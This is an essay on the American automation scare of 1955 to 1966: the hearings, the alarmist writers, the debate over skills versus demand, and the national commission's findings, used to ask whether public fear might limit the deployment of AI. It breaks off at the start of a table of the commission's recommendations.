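# What earlier automation scares reveal about political limits on rapid AI deployment

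## Automation scares and political limits: the terms and the timeline

An automation scare is a period of widespread public fear that new machines will soon destroy jobs faster than new jobs appear. The United States went through one in the late 1950s and early 1960s, as self-regulating machinery and computers spread through factories and offices. Congress held hearings, paid for retraining and set up a national commission, and some unions bargained over the machines directly. Almost nobody in government tried to block the machines. That record bears on whether public opposition will slow the deployment of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), change the terms on which firms deploy it, or do neither.

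People had worried about machines and jobs before. The Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century, destroyed power looms. Perspectives Daily (2017) reported on a briefing to Congress in which historians said that President Roosevelt and others feared "technological unemployment" in the 1930s, and that some people called for a "science holiday". A writer for the trade magazine American Machinist later described a debate that raged during the Depression, faded when World War II brought full employment, and returned in the 1950s and early 1960s. The fear is plainly related to how hard it is to find a job, but that can't be the only cause, since the 1950s were mostly prosperous.

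### Automation, displacement and technological unemployment

The word "automation" had no agreed meaning. In the Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955), a congressional subcommittee called it a word "not yet in standard dictionaries" and offered two meanings. The shorter one came from a witness, who defined it as "the automatic handling of parts between progressive production processes". One machine passes a half-finished part to the next, and no one has to lift it. The more exact meaning involved feedback. Electronic sensors check the work and send the result back to an earlier stage, so that the machine can correct itself when, say, a cutting tool wears down. The subcommittee still used the word loosely, as the public already did, for new automatic and electronic processes and for rapid technical progress in general. In the 1960s some writers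 preferred "cybernation", meaning computers joined to self-regulating machines.

Two further terms matter more, because people confused them constantly. Displacement is the loss of particular jobs by particular workers because of a machine, whatever happens to total employment. Technological unemployment is a lasting rise in the general unemployment rate caused by labour-saving technology. (The economist John Maynard Keynes used the phrase in 1930 for something he expected to be temporary, as Akst (2013), in *Automation Anxiety*, notes; the lasting kind is what frightened people in the 1960s.)

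An invented example shows the difference between the two. A town has 1,000 people in its labour force and 50 of them are out of work, so its unemployment rate is 5 percent. A radio factory there employs 100 people, who each make 10 radios a day. The owner buys machines that let each worker make 20. If the factory still sells 1,000 radios a day, it needs only 50 workers, and the owner lays off the other 50. These layoffs are displacement, and for the moment they double the town's unemployment rate to 10 percent.

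What happens next depends largely on spending. Radios now cost less to make, and the savings go to customers if the price falls, to the remaining workers if they win a raise, or otherwise to the owner. The price might fall so far that the factory sells 2,000 radios a day and needs 100 workers again. Or radio sales might stay flat while people spend the money on restaurant meals and house repairs, and those businesses hire 50 people. Either way, the unemployment rate returns to 5 percent. Workers have still been displaced, though. The new jobs may go to people who were already looking for work while a 55-year-old assembler never finds another, and that change won't appear in the unemployment rate. The town has technological unemployment only if the 50 lost jobs are never replaced, either because the money goes unspent or because the new work requires skills that no unemployed person has.

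For a whole country the same reasoning becomes a sum. The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), set it out. Output per man-hour, which is production divided by hours worked, was the usual measure of productivity at the time. To keep the unemployment rate steady, an economy needs:

growth of output = growth of output per man-hour + growth of the labour force − yearly decline in average hours

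The commissioners expected output per man-hour to rise by about 2.8 percent a year and the labour force by about 1.9 percent, while hours had been shrinking by 0.3 or 0.4 percent a year. Output, and the total demand to buy it (all spending on goods and services), therefore had to grow by more than 4 percent a year to keep unemployment steady. Unemployment would fall if output grew faster than that and rise if it grew more slowly. This calculation is an accounting relationship and does not by itself show what causes what. As the commissioners pointed out, a change in one of these rates may well change the others.

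Farming shows how far displacement can go while total employment grows. By the commission's figures, farm productivity rose 5.7 percent a year after the war, while farm output rose only 1.4 percent a year. The number of farm owners and workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. Over nearly the same period, total employment rose by more than a fifth. Many of the people who left the land still did badly, and the commissioners wrote that too many had "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto".

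There was also confusion in the other direction, when people took the effect on a single workplace for the effect on the nation. In 1963, Akst recounts, *Life* magazine printed a photograph of the Milwaukee-Matic, a machine tool controlled by punched paper tape, surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace. A union official at one plant that had installed it predicted that 60 percent of the members there would lose their jobs without a shorter work week. This was serious for those members, but the country had 180 of the machines, which at 18 workers each could replace 3,240 people in a labour force of about 74 million.

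Displacement can still matter politically. An average of 3.9 million Americans were unemployed in 1964, but the commission counted 14.1 million who were out of work at some point that year, for various reasons. Between a third and a half of them had lost their jobs permanently or indefinitely. Job losses are also concentrated in particular places. The 1955 subcommittee had heard that automation in Detroit meant unemployment in South Bend, Indiana, and that the railroads' switch from steam to diesel had contributed to persistent unemployment in Altoona, Pennsylvania. A town like Altoona can take its grievance to its congressman even when the national unemployment rate is low.

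### What counts as a political limit

A political limit is a law, contract, ruling or credible threat that makes deployment later, smaller, more expensive or otherwise different from what the machine's owners would choose. A union contract can be one, and so can a threatened strike that never takes place, if it makes the owner change plans. The table sorts limits into five levels, from the most restrictive to no limit at all, and applies each to the radio factory.

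| Step | At the radio factory | Usual effect on deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit | The state bans the machines. | Stops it there, though the owner may build elsewhere |
| Delay | The owner must wait two years, or until an inquiry finishes. | Slows it |
| Attach conditions | The owner may install the machines but may shrink the workforce only by attrition, as people retire or leave. | Mostly shapes it; strict conditions also slow it |
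| Make the user pay or compensate | The owner must give each laid-off worker a year's wages. | Shapes it, unless the charge makes the machines a bad buy |
| Leave alone | The owner installs the machines at will, and the government may retrain the 50 workers at public expense. | Neither |

Retraining belongs on the last step because taxpayers bear the cost. It does not change the owner's costs or returns from using the machine, so it may help workers a great deal without limiting the machine's use. Much of what governments do during an automation scare works the same way, and it is easy to mistake for a limit on automation.

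The last column distinguishes slowing, which makes deployment later or smaller, from shaping, which changes its terms, place or beneficiaries without much changing its pace. Whether a measure slows or shapes can depend on the amount of money involved. Suppose the 50 laid-off workers earned $5,000 a year each. The machines save the owner $250,000 a year in wages, and a year's severance for everyone costs $250,000 once. The owner recovers the investment a year later and very probably still buys the machines, so the severance moves money to the workers and barely changes the pace. Ten years' severance would cost $2.5 million, which could delay or prevent the purchase.

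American politicians and officials in these years talked mostly about shaping. The 1955 subcommittee urged managers to treat the costs of displacement and retraining as charges against the savings from automation. This would have been the fourth step on the scale if it had been compulsory, but it never was. President Lyndon Johnson, asking Congress to create the national commission, wanted advice on how to get "maximum benefits with the least possible harmful effects". The "robot tax" that some people proposed after the 2008 financial crisis would also make the user pay. The "science holiday" of the 1930s was a call for delay, and it targeted research rather than use.

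Development means inventing a technology and making it work. Deployment means putting it into use, and diffusion is its spread from the first user to most of those who could use it. Years can separate these stages. For the commission, Frank Lynn studied 20 major innovations and found that those from after 1945 took about nine years to go from discovery to recognised commercial promise, then about five more to reach the market. Edwin Mansfield studied 12 innovations in four industries and found that, after the first firm adopted one, half the firms in the industry took between one and 15 years to follow. Both samples are small, as the commissioners admitted, but there is little doubt that the process was slow. Steam and diesel locomotives, for example, were both in use for at least 30 years.

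A government can restrict a machine's use in factories while leaving research on it free, or the reverse, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. Machines also spread slowly when nobody opposes them, because old equipment still works and new equipment costs money. A slow spread is therefore evidence of political limits only if there is some reason to think the owners wanted to go faster.

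### The scare, 1955 to 1966

After the war the word "automation" came into wide use before it had a settled meaning. Congress's Subcommittee on Economic Stabilization held hearings on automation from 14 to 28 October 1955 (*Automation and technological change*, 1955). Unemployment was low that year, averaging 4.4 percent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey*, 2024). The subcommittee, under Representative Wright Patman of Texas, heard from company presidents, engineers and union leaders, including Walter Reuther of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, and found that no witness opposed automation. Its members were most disturbed by a shortage of scientists, technicians and skilled workers. They saw no need for broad new economic legislation, since the Employment Act of 1946 already committed the government to keeping employment up. However,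 they added that a serious recession might make adjustment much more painful.

Two recessions followed. The NBER (National Bureau of Economic Research), the private body whose economists date American business cycles, dates the first from August 1957 to April 1958 and the second from April 1960 to February 1961. Unemployment rose from 4.1 to 7.4 percent in the first and from 5.2 to 6.9 percent in the second, according to figures compiled by Visual Capitalist. In 1960, when unemployment averaged 5.5 percent, West Coast longshoremen and their employers signed an agreement that traded work rules, the contract terms and customs that fix how a job is done, for money and guarantees. Unemployment kept rising after the second recession formally ended, reaching 7.1 percent in May 1961. That month President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for retraining several hundred thousand workers over four years.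 Congress passed a retraining act in 1962, when the rate was about 5.6 percent. The rate stayed near that level for much of 1962 and 1963, according to Coleman's *Unemployment Rates by President, 1948-2020*. Unemployment was 5.4 percent when a large tax cut came in early 1964, and 5.1 percent that August, when *Public Law 88-444* (1964) created the national commission. The commissioners put unemployment at 4.0 percent as they finished their report, and it had fallen to 3.8 percent by the month of the report's release, February 1966.

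Congress set up a commission to study the cause of unemployment more than three years after the rate peaked in 1961, and by the time the commission reported, the rate was not much more than half that peak. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books remarked that the economy was already booming when Congress acted, and that the commission's job was "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". Even when unemployment was at its worst, people could not tell how much of it was due to automation. "The Automation Jobless", a February 1961 *TIME* article found by the economics blogger at Conversable Economist, conceded that no one had yet separated the jobs lost to automation from those lost to the slump, but reported that many labour experts put much of the blame on automation.

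Public fear of automation can therefore last for years without producing a limit on machines. For fear to lead to a limit, workers or voters would have to blame the machine, even though a recession or a competitor might have eliminated the same job. They would also have to want the machine held back. The union leaders of 1955 did not ask for that. They were concerned about what happened to displaced workers, and retraining, relocation and severance pay all address that concern without delaying the machine. People who want a limit also need a veto point, a place in a political or economic process where one group can stop or delay a decision, such as a licensing board or a picket line at a pier. Finally, the limit would have to outlast the slump that made it popular and withstand the owner's option of installing the machine in another town.

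## Why many people in the early 1960s expected automation to end most work

In late March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution argued in a memorandum to President Johnson that the American system of jobs and wages could not last. The three revolutions were in cybernation, nuclear weapons and human rights, and most of the text concerned cybernation. According to Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*, W. H. Ferry, who was associated with a foundation called the Fund for the Republic, prepared the memorandum with the science writer Gerald Piel and the economist Robert Theobald. The signers included the civil rights leader Bayard Rustin, the union leader Ralph Helstein and two economists, Robert Heilbroner and Ben Seligman. They believed that self-regulating machines would soon let the country produce almost without limit while needing fewer and fewer people.

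Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, the study of control and communication, had similarly warned in 1950 that automatic machinery would bring unemployment far worse than that of the 1930s, probably within ten to twenty years. In 1962 the social scientist Donald Michael made the fullest version of the case in a pamphlet. *Cybernation*, a review in Dissent, described the pamphlet as casting an exceptionally harsh light on society's future. These writers formed a fairly small circle: Michael wrote for a centre that belonged to the Fund for the Republic and drew on Wiener, while Heilbroner and Seligman both signed the memorandum. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if each had reached it independently.

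### From new machines to the end of jobs

The alarmed writers first claimed that cybernation was a new kind of change. Earlier machines had mostly replaced muscle. In *Cybernation*, Michael (1962) coined the word for both machines that sense and handle objects and computers that calculate and decide, and thought that together they could replace judgement too. Engineers could also redesign a whole process to suit the machines. Electronics firms, for example, automated production by switching to printed circuits, which eliminated most of the wiring. In *Cybernation and Human Rights*, Theobald (1964) also called the change "something completely new" and wrote that the latest machines could practically repair themselves.

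Michael's evidence that machines could think came from Wiener, who reported that checkers programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Michael expected that within two decades machines outside the laboratory would do original thinking as well as most "middle-level people". Checkers was weak evidence for this because, unlike a manager's usual work, it has fixed rules and a clear winner.

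The common reply to such forecasts was that displaced factory workers would find jobs in services. Michael offered his strongest evidence against this reply. He reported that the Census Bureau had needed 4,100 statisticians to tabulate its results in 1950 but only 50 in 1960, and that automatic elevators had displaced 40,000 operators in New York. The Bell telephone system was handling 50 percent more calls than ten years earlier with only 10 percent more staff. He also cited the management scholars Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler, who had predicted in 1958 that computers would take over much of the work of middle managers. The Bell figures show that a service business could grow with little hiring, but Bell was still adding staff.

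Even if machines could do all this, people might buy so much more that firms would still need the workers, as in the invented radio factory when the price of its radios fell. Heilbroner doubted this because he thought there was a ceiling on total demand for marketable goods and services. According to Akst, this led to a dispute with Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics. Simon had predicted that average family income would be $28,000, in 1966 dollars, after the turn of the century. Heilbroner pointed out that at Simon's growth rate of 3 percent a year, it would reach $224,000 within a century, and he could not picture families spending that much unless the economy became "a collective vomitorium". Simon replied that, with a little warning, people would find reasonable ways to spend it.

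Neither Seligman nor Heilbroner had direct evidence about families that rich. Seligman could plausibly argue that Americans would not buy enough extra cars, steel, food and clothing to restore the jobs lost in making them, but that shows a limit only for particular goods. Farming had already reached such a limit, and total employment had kept growing because people spent their money on other things. Heilbroner concluded that work itself would run out, which required the stronger assumption that people would reach the limit for everything at once.

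The last step in the argument was that an economy that eliminated jobs would also eliminate its customers, because most people could buy things only with their wages. Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964) argued that capitalism could not solve this problem, while the Ad Hoc Committee thought the government could solve it by paying people directly. Michael noticed that the problem might also limit automation even without a law, because firms with poorer customers would have less money to automate and less to gain from it.

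Some of the statistics were weaker than they looked. Michael quoted figures showing a fall in car industry employment from 746,000 in 1955 to 614,000 in November 1960. But 1955 was a boom year and November 1960 fell in a recession, so some of those 132,000 jobs disappeared because people were buying fewer cars. His figures for chemicals are better evidence, since production jobs there had fallen by 3 percent since 1956 while output rose by 27 percent, but they show a large gain in productivity and only a small loss of jobs.

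In Commentary in 1964, Seligman tried to calculate how many new jobs the country needed each year. Productivity had grown by 2 percent a year from 1909 to 1947, by about 3 percent from 1947 to 1960 and by 3.6 percent from 1960 to 1963. With 60 million people in the private labour force, he calculated that the economy needed 2.1 million new jobs a year to offset productivity growth at the latest rate, and another 1.5 million for young people starting work. Together these equal 6 percent of the private labour force, so on his figures private output had to grow by about 6 percent a year to keep unemployment steady. The national commission later put the requirement for the whole economy at a little over 4 percent. The largest part of the difference comes from his productivity figure. The economy spent most of 1960 to 1963 recovering from a recession, and output per man-hour tends to rise quickly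 in a recovery because firms can produce more with the staff they already have.

Michael argued that the harm might be greater than the layoffs suggested, because firms often automated by not hiring, and the people hurt most might be those who never got the job. The Labor Department expected 26 million adolescents to look for work during the 1960s. James Conant, a former president of Harvard, had found that in one almost entirely Black slum 70 percent of people aged 16 to 21 were out of school and unemployed. Michael recognised that discrimination and poor schooling also kept Black workers out of jobs. He thought cybernation would make things worse by removing the dock, factory and mine jobs that had been their steadiest source of work.

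### Too few skills or too little spending

Economists debated the narrower question of why unemployment stayed above 5 percent while the economy grew. Charles Killingsworth, a labour economist at Michigan State University, blamed a mismatch between workers' skills and the new jobs. He told a Senate subcommittee in 1963 that technology had reduced the demand for workers with little schooling and raised it for the well educated. His main evidence was that unemployment had risen since 1950 among the least educated men and fallen among college graduates. The president's Council of Economic Advisers blamed weak total demand. Its members answered that weak demand would also produce high unemployment among the unskilled, because employers always lay off the least skilled first when business is slack and take them back when it improves.

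Suppose the invented town from the radio example has 50 unemployed assemblers. If employers there also have 50 openings for electricians that they cannot fill, the problem is a mismatch of skills, and training the assemblers as electricians would help. If there are no openings at all, the problem is weak demand, and the assemblers would still be unemployed after the training.

Seligman was on the mismatch side, though he doubted that training could rescue most of the unemployed. He pointed to several hundred unfilled printing jobs in Washington, and to years when national output grew by as much as 6 percent without producing jobs for the people who most needed them. Defenders of automation replied that the country had added 4.3 million nonfarm jobs between 1957 and 1963. Seligman broke that number down:

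| Source of the new jobs, 1957 to 1963 | Share |
|---|---|
| Federal, state and local government | 46 percent |
| Government purchasing | 19 percent |
| Nonprofit institutions | 16 percent |
| Part-time jobs from private demand | 14 percent |
| Full-time jobs from industry's own efforts | 5 percent |

He took this to mean that private industry had nearly stopped creating full-time work. It may have, but the period began near the top of a boom, ran through two recessions and ended with unemployment still high. Weak demand would also have held back private hiring, so we can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

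The United States had no national count of unfilled jobs, which would have helped show whether unemployment came from a mismatch between workers and jobs or from weak demand. Many vacancies would have suggested mismatch, and few would have suggested weak demand. Seligman wanted the government to encourage employers to register vacancies with the public employment service. By 1955, a subcommittee of the Joint Committee on the Economic Report had asked for better statistics on productivity and shifts between occupations.

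The other test was to raise demand and see who found work. Seligman wrote in Commentary that the 1964 tax cut was supposed to add $30 billion of spending, but he thought it would do little for miners and packinghouse workers. The Council trusted in the "proven capacity for a free labor market" to match workers with jobs once there was enough demand. Killingsworth expected a severe shortage of highly educated workers well before unemployment fell to 4 percent. Unemployment was down to 3.8 percent by February 1966, and the national commission sided mostly with the Council. The Vietnam War was by then adding to government spending and drawing young men into the armed forces, so the test was not clean, but the result fit the Council's view better than its critics' view.

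Neither explanation gave the government a reason to restrict machines. Training and help with moving could address a mismatch, while a tax cut or public spending could address weak demand. The Council's members openly opposed restriction. Seligman quoted their objection that some schemes for protecting workers could not protect them completely "without unduly slowing the pace of technical advance".

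### What witnesses told Congress and workers told a pollster

The subcommittee that held the 1955 hearings reported that "not a single witness" opposed automation. The strongest potential counterexample is Walter Reuther, the union leader who gave some of the gloomiest testimony. Time's *Automation* reports that Reuther described an engine-block line where 41 workers did what had once taken 117, and warned that the country could drift into "mass unemployment and catastrophic depression". But he asked the government for planning and did not ask it to stop the line, so on this evidence the subcommittee's statement holds up.

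It was not a survey of opinion, however. Of the 27 witnesses the subcommittee listed, 14 came from business, six from unions and the rest from government, universities and research bodies. None of them appeared simply as a laid-off worker. The subcommittee's members also admitted to passing over what might have been "normal differences in emphasis" to present as much agreement as possible.

Union witnesses and industrialists disagreed about working hours. The manufacturing week had fallen from about 60 hours around 1900 to about 45 in the mid-1920s and 40 in 1955. Union witnesses tended to expect it to keep falling markedly. Most of the industrialists expected people to want new products more than free time, and some foresaw a shortage of workers. The shortage of scientists and technicians greatly disturbed the subcommittee, partly because its members had heard that the Soviet Union was graduating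 engineers at nearly twice the American rate.

By 1960, when another congressional subcommittee took up automation, union leaders were describing machines in shops and offices. Michael quotes two of them. James Suffridge of the retail clerks' union said that a chain of more than 100 clothing stores sent its sales tags to a computer centre that worked out what was selling. Howard Coughlin of the office employees' union, who had also testified in 1955, described an "electronic sales girl" at Macy's, a vending machine that sold 36 different items and gave change for a five-dollar bill. The two men represented clerical and sales workers, whose jobs were supposed to absorb the people leaving factories.

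Factory workers may have been less welcoming than their leaders. An article from the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), a free-market group, reports a Public Opinion Index poll of more than a thousand of them. The workers favored bringing in more new and improved machines by roughly three to one, but opposed "more automation" by three to two. The article treats the two questions as identical and says the word had become a "bogey-man". The workers may instead have seen a real difference, since an improved machine can make a worker's job easier and an automatic one can eliminate it. The numbers need some caution because the article paraphrases the questions and argues against union demands. Workers who disliked automation also did not necessarily want to strike over it or have the government forbid it.

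### Income and shorter hours

The alarmed writers differed over how soon the jobs would go and what the country should do.

| Writer | Forecast | By when | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener | Unemployment far worse than in the 1930s | 1960 to 1970 | That unions adopt a policy on automatic machinery |
| Michael | Machines do most of the routine factory and office tasks they are capable of | About 1982 | Immediate economic "first aid", long-range planning and some control |
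| Ad Hoc Committee | Almost unlimited output with ever fewer workers | Already under way in 1964 | A guaranteed income, public works and economic planning |
| Heilbroner | Human labour gradually becomes redundant | No date | Signed the committee's memorandum |
| Seligman | A relative few workers supply everyone's material needs | 1974 to 1984 | Public works, a smaller workforce and income for those unlikely to work again |

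None of them campaigned for a halt to automation. Wiener came closest in 1949, when he wrote to Reuther offering to support the union whether it tried to secure the profits of the new machines for workers or decided to suppress the ideas completely. The Ad Hoc Committee's long list of proposals included government restraint on the deployment of technology, along with cheap housing, public transport and the redistribution of income, but its central demand was a minimum income guaranteed by the state. *To get the whole world out of bed*, a hostile critique in Modern Age, summarized the thirty-two signers as wanting everyone to have "an adequate income as a matter of right".

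This was because most of them thought automation would produce great wealth and that the problem was how to share it. Stopping the machines would have meant giving up that wealth. Akst notes that the philosopher Herbert Marcuse even called automation "the first prerequisite for freedom", because it could release people from dull work.

An income guarantee could still limit deployment, depending on who paid for it. Taxpayers would have financed the committee's income floor, so an owner would have had almost the same reasons as before to buy a machine. Some unions, however, wanted employers to guarantee an annual wage. The article from FEE argued that this would penalise firms for installing labour-saving devices and so hold back technology. That objection was sound if firms had to keep paying workers they no longer needed.

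Shorter hours, meant to protect jobs, could have encouraged automation instead. Electrical workers had recently won a 25-hour week, to President Kennedy's annoyance, and many unionists wanted shorter hours for the same pay. A worker who earns $100 for 40 hours costs $2.50 an hour. If the week falls to 30 hours at the same pay, the cost rises by a third to $3.33, which gives the owner a stronger reason to buy a machine. Michael objected instead that shorter shifts can spread a job among more people but do nothing for workers whose task has disappeared.

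Michael was also the writer who thought hardest about limiting the machines directly. He considered a moratorium on developing cybernation but rejected it. Much of science depended on computers, so a moratorium would have stopped almost all new technology while the United States was competing with Europe and the Soviet Union. He did think "some sort of control" over who could install the machines, and where, would be necessary, and he predicted that the government would one day keep machines out of some public jobs because of the unemployment they would cause.

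Michael did not expect cybernation to be controlled in time. Officials would have to justify controls with doubtful estimates, because no one would know until afterwards whether a particular machine had reduced employment. Regulatory agencies had seldom used their powers vigorously, and Congress was unlikely to create a stronger one before a crisis. Competing firms could not agree to slow down without breaking the antitrust laws. By the time people could see the damage and trace it to cybernation, the equipment would be running, and a firm that removed it would have to rebuild its old system without knowing whether its competitors would do the same. The large unions might have pressed the government to act, but Michael feared that by then they would have lost too many blue-collar members to have much influence.

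## The national automation commission and its answer

Donald Michael had doubted that the government would control the new machines in time. In August 1964, two years after his pamphlet appeared, Congress created a commission to study them. The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress reported in February 1966 that technology helps determine which workers lose their jobs, while total demand mostly determines how many people are out of work. Its members wanted the government to keep demand high and spend more on jobs, incomes and training, and they rejected holding productivity back.

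### A mandate to promote technology

Senators had been proposing a commission since 1963, and by the following summer they had four competing bills. *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), the record of a U.S. Senate hearing on 6 July, contains the bills and the arguments over them. One bill fixed the number of seats for industry and unions and added six senior officials. Another included senators and representatives. President Johnson's bill, which became the basis of the law, excluded everyone in government. The Council of Economic Advisers argued that a mixed panel suits a problem people already understand, but that private experts first had to define this one.

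Senator Joseph Clark of Pennsylvania, who chaired the hearing, supported the bill but wasn't sure what the commission would add. His subcommittee had just published a long report on the subject, and he asked Commerce Secretary Luther Hodges what a commission could tell the public that the subcommittee had not. Hodges replied that it could coordinate everyone's recommendations. Clark also worried that the study would become an excuse to put off legislation until 1966. Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz assured him that it would not, and pointed to the tax cut, the improved retraining law and the Civil Rights Act. These were substantial measures, but none of them restricted an owner's freedom to install machines.

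Congress did not ask the commission to consider such restrictions. Public Law 88-444 required the members to assess the pace of technological change, describe its effects on jobs over the next ten years and identify community needs that new technology could meet. It also required them to recommend ways for governments to "support and promote technological change", to help people change occupations or move, and to share the costs that fell on displaced workers. Congress had therefore more or less ruled out slowing technology before the commissioners came out against it.

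Hodges wanted the commission to look for obstacles to new machines. He told the senators that value added per employee in the motor vehicle industry (the value of shipments less the cost of materials, divided by the number of workers) ranged from $6,680 at the less efficient plants to $23,470 at the best. He wondered how much unemployment came from firms that had failed to modernise. The figures don't measure that, and Hodges admitted that they reflect more than efficiency, but his testimony shows that one of the departments backing the commission hoped it would speed up automation.

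### Who sat on the commission

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for five seats each for management and labour. The House committee's version of the bill required equal numbers of the two, with at least two of each. Clark would have preferred "experienced brains, without regard to where they come from". These 14 people signed the report:

| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Unions | Joseph Beirne (Communications Workers), Albert Hayes (Machinists), Walter Reuther (United Automobile Workers) |
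| Companies | Patrick Haggerty (Texas Instruments), Edwin Land (Polaroid), Philip Sporn (American Electric Power), Thomas Watson (IBM) |
| Universities | Howard Bowen, economist and chairman (Iowa); Robert Solow, economist (MIT); Daniel Bell, sociologist (Columbia); Benjamin Aaron, labour lawyer (California) |
| Other organisations | Whitney Young (National Urban League), Anna Rosenberg Hoffman (Anna M. Rosenberg Associates), Robert Ryan (a regional development corporation in Pennsylvania) |

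The commission's members met for two days a month from January 1965 and described the result as their "combined judgment and general agreement". Members who objected to a particular finding could add a signed comment. A group that works by general agreement has trouble recommending anything that would hurt one side. A heavy charge on employers needed the consent of four company men, and a curb on unions needed the consent of three union leaders. The Treasury had no seat, so it was probably easiest to agree on measures that taxpayers would finance.

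Watson had a more direct conflict of interest. He took part in the discussions but dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers, because IBM made and sold them.

Economists had more influence than their two seats suggest. McGee describes in *Confronting Automation* how the Johnson administration sought guidance from economists inside and outside the government during the "automation panic", although their advice was heavily contested and sometimes contradictory. The commission's central argument, about total demand, was the one the Council of Economic Advisers had been making against Killingsworth.

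### Why technology "eliminates jobs, not work"

The commissioners first considered whether technology was advancing faster than before. They had no direct way to measure this, so they used output per man-hour. In the private economy it had risen by about 2 percent a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1965. Output per man-hour doubles in 36 years at 2 percent growth and in about 24 years at 3 percent. But much of the acceleration came from farming. Without agriculture, the rate rose only from 2 percent to 2.5 percent, and the earlier period included the Depression. The commissioners concluded that the pace had increased but that there had been no "sharp break".

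The commission distinguished displacement from the general level of unemployment. In its best-known phrase, technology "eliminates jobs, not work". The commission meant that people always want more things done, and employers will hire someone to do them as long as customers have the money to pay.

The commissioners pictured the labour market as a line of workers, with those employers find most attractive at the front. Employers hire from the front and stop when they have enough people. Schooling, experience and prejudice all affect a person's place. A new machine may send a skilled welder to the back, and retraining may move the welder forward again, ahead of somebody else. How far down the line employers hire depends on how much they can sell, not on the machine or the retraining.

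If this picture is right, a boom should help the people at the back most, as the Council had argued. During 1965, unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent among workers with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8 to 4.1 percent among those who had only finished high school, and from 1.5 to 1.4 percent among college graduates. One good year is not much evidence, but it went against the prediction that the new economy would have no jobs for people with little schooling.

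Senator Jennings Randolph of West Virginia asked the Bureau of the Budget how many federal employees the government's computers would displace in the 1965 fiscal year. The answer, according to the U.S. Senate record, was 4,141 out of about 2.25 million. At the Treasury, computers would displace 717 people while total employment grew by 1,990. At the Defense Department, they would displace 2,050 while employment fell by 17,080, so most of that decline had to have another cause. The Bureau expected nearly all of the displaced employees to move to other jobs, which a large and mostly growing employer can arrange more easily than a coal town can.

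Coal miners were the commissioners' main example of the harm displacement can do. Wirtz told the senators that employment in bituminous coal had fallen from 436,100 in 1948 to 127,600 in 1963. The commissioners recognised that the worst cases involved people with very specialised skills in isolated places, and that nobody had a good measure of their distress. Higher national spending might create as many jobs as the mines had lost, but those jobs might be hundreds of miles away.

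### The arithmetic of unemployment, 1953 to 1965

Under the commission's rule, output must grow as fast as productivity and the labour force combined, less any fall in hours, to keep unemployment steady. In the invented town, 950 of the 1,000 people in the labour force have jobs. Each works 2,000 hours a year and produces $10 worth of goods an hour, so the town's annual output is $19 million. The next year, better machines raise output per hour by 3 percent to $10.30, and 20 more people start looking for work, while hours stay the same. The number of jobs now depends on how much the town can sell.

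| Growth of output | People at work | Unemployed | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 922 | 98 | 9.6 percent |
| 3 percent | 950 | 70 | 6.9 percent |
| 5 percent | 968 | 52 | 5.1 percent |
| 6 percent | 978 | 42 | 4.1 percent |

With 3 percent growth, the town still has 950 jobs, but 20 more people want one. Growth of about 5 percent would have kept the unemployment rate nearly unchanged with the same machines, but anybody who saw the new machines and the idle school-leavers might well blame the machines. Shorter hours would also help a little. If everybody worked half a percent less, 3 percent growth would support 955 jobs.

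The commissioners thought something similar had happened to the country. From 1953 to 1960 the labour force grew by 1.5 percent a year, faster than in the previous six years, while output growth fell from 5.2 to 2.4 percent a year. Unemployment rose from 2.9 percent in 1953 to 5.6 percent at the end of 1960. Output then grew by about 4.6 percent a year through 1965, and unemployment fell to 4.1 percent.

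They calculated that an extra 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have prevented the rise in unemployment in the 1950s. Unemployment rose by 2.7 points in seven years, or a little under 0.4 points a year, so output would have had to grow by about 2.8 percent a year instead of 2.4 percent to prevent it.

However, according to a footnote, this assumes that productivity would have grown no faster than it actually did. If output growth of 2.8 percent was enough to keep unemployment steady while the labour force grew by 1.5 percent and hours fell by 0.3 or 0.4 percent, then output per man-hour was rising by only 1.6 or 1.7 percent a year. The postwar trend for the whole economy was 2.8 percent. Had productivity grown at that rate, output would have had to grow by about 4 percent a year to keep unemployment steady, and the shortfall would have been about 1.5 points. That larger shortfall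 may be the better guide to what the government would have had to do, since productivity tends to rise in a recovery, and the 0.4 figure probably understates the task.

Slow productivity growth is also awkward for anyone who blames automation for the unemployment of the late 1950s. On the commission's figures, output per worker rose by roughly 1.3 percent a year from 1953 to 1960, when unemployment was rising, and by about 3 percent a year from 1960 to 1965, when it was falling. Part of the difference is the normal effect of a recovery. Still, if machines had been the main cause, one would expect the opposite pattern. (The commissioners confused matters by writing that productivity had risen faster than usual in the late 1950s. This is hard to reconcile with their footnote unless they had other years in mind.)

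Henry Ford II, the head of Ford Motor Company, had used similar evidence in January 1962. He belonged to the President's Advisory Committee on Labor-Management Policy, which had business, union and public members. The U.S. Senate reprinted the committee's report on automation with the 1964 hearing. Ford dissented from the report because he thought it treated automation as a significant cause of unemployment, and he pointed out that recent productivity growth was well below the postwar average. The economist Arthur Burns, who also dissented, knew of no evidence that technology was a major cause of recent unemployment.

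The rule implies four ways to hold unemployment down: slower productivity growth, slower labour force growth, shorter hours or faster output growth. The commissioners chose faster output growth. They called deliberately slowing productivity growth "utterly self-defeating", mainly because it would hurt wages and living standards. They admitted that it might raise employment in the short run and said that its long-run effect on employment was uncertain.

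The report is often associated with a stronger statement: "There should be no thought of deliberately slowing down the rate of technological advancement". Bowen wrote that sentence in an introduction the members had asked him for, which a footnote says is not part of the official report. The official text is slightly more open. In a chapter on national goals, the members wrote that the country has to decide which policies it needs to encourage or inhibit possible changes, but they did not name any technology they wanted to inhibit.

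### What the commission recommended

Most of the main proposals would have cost the federal government money and cost the owners of machines nothing directly.

| Proposal | Target or cost | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
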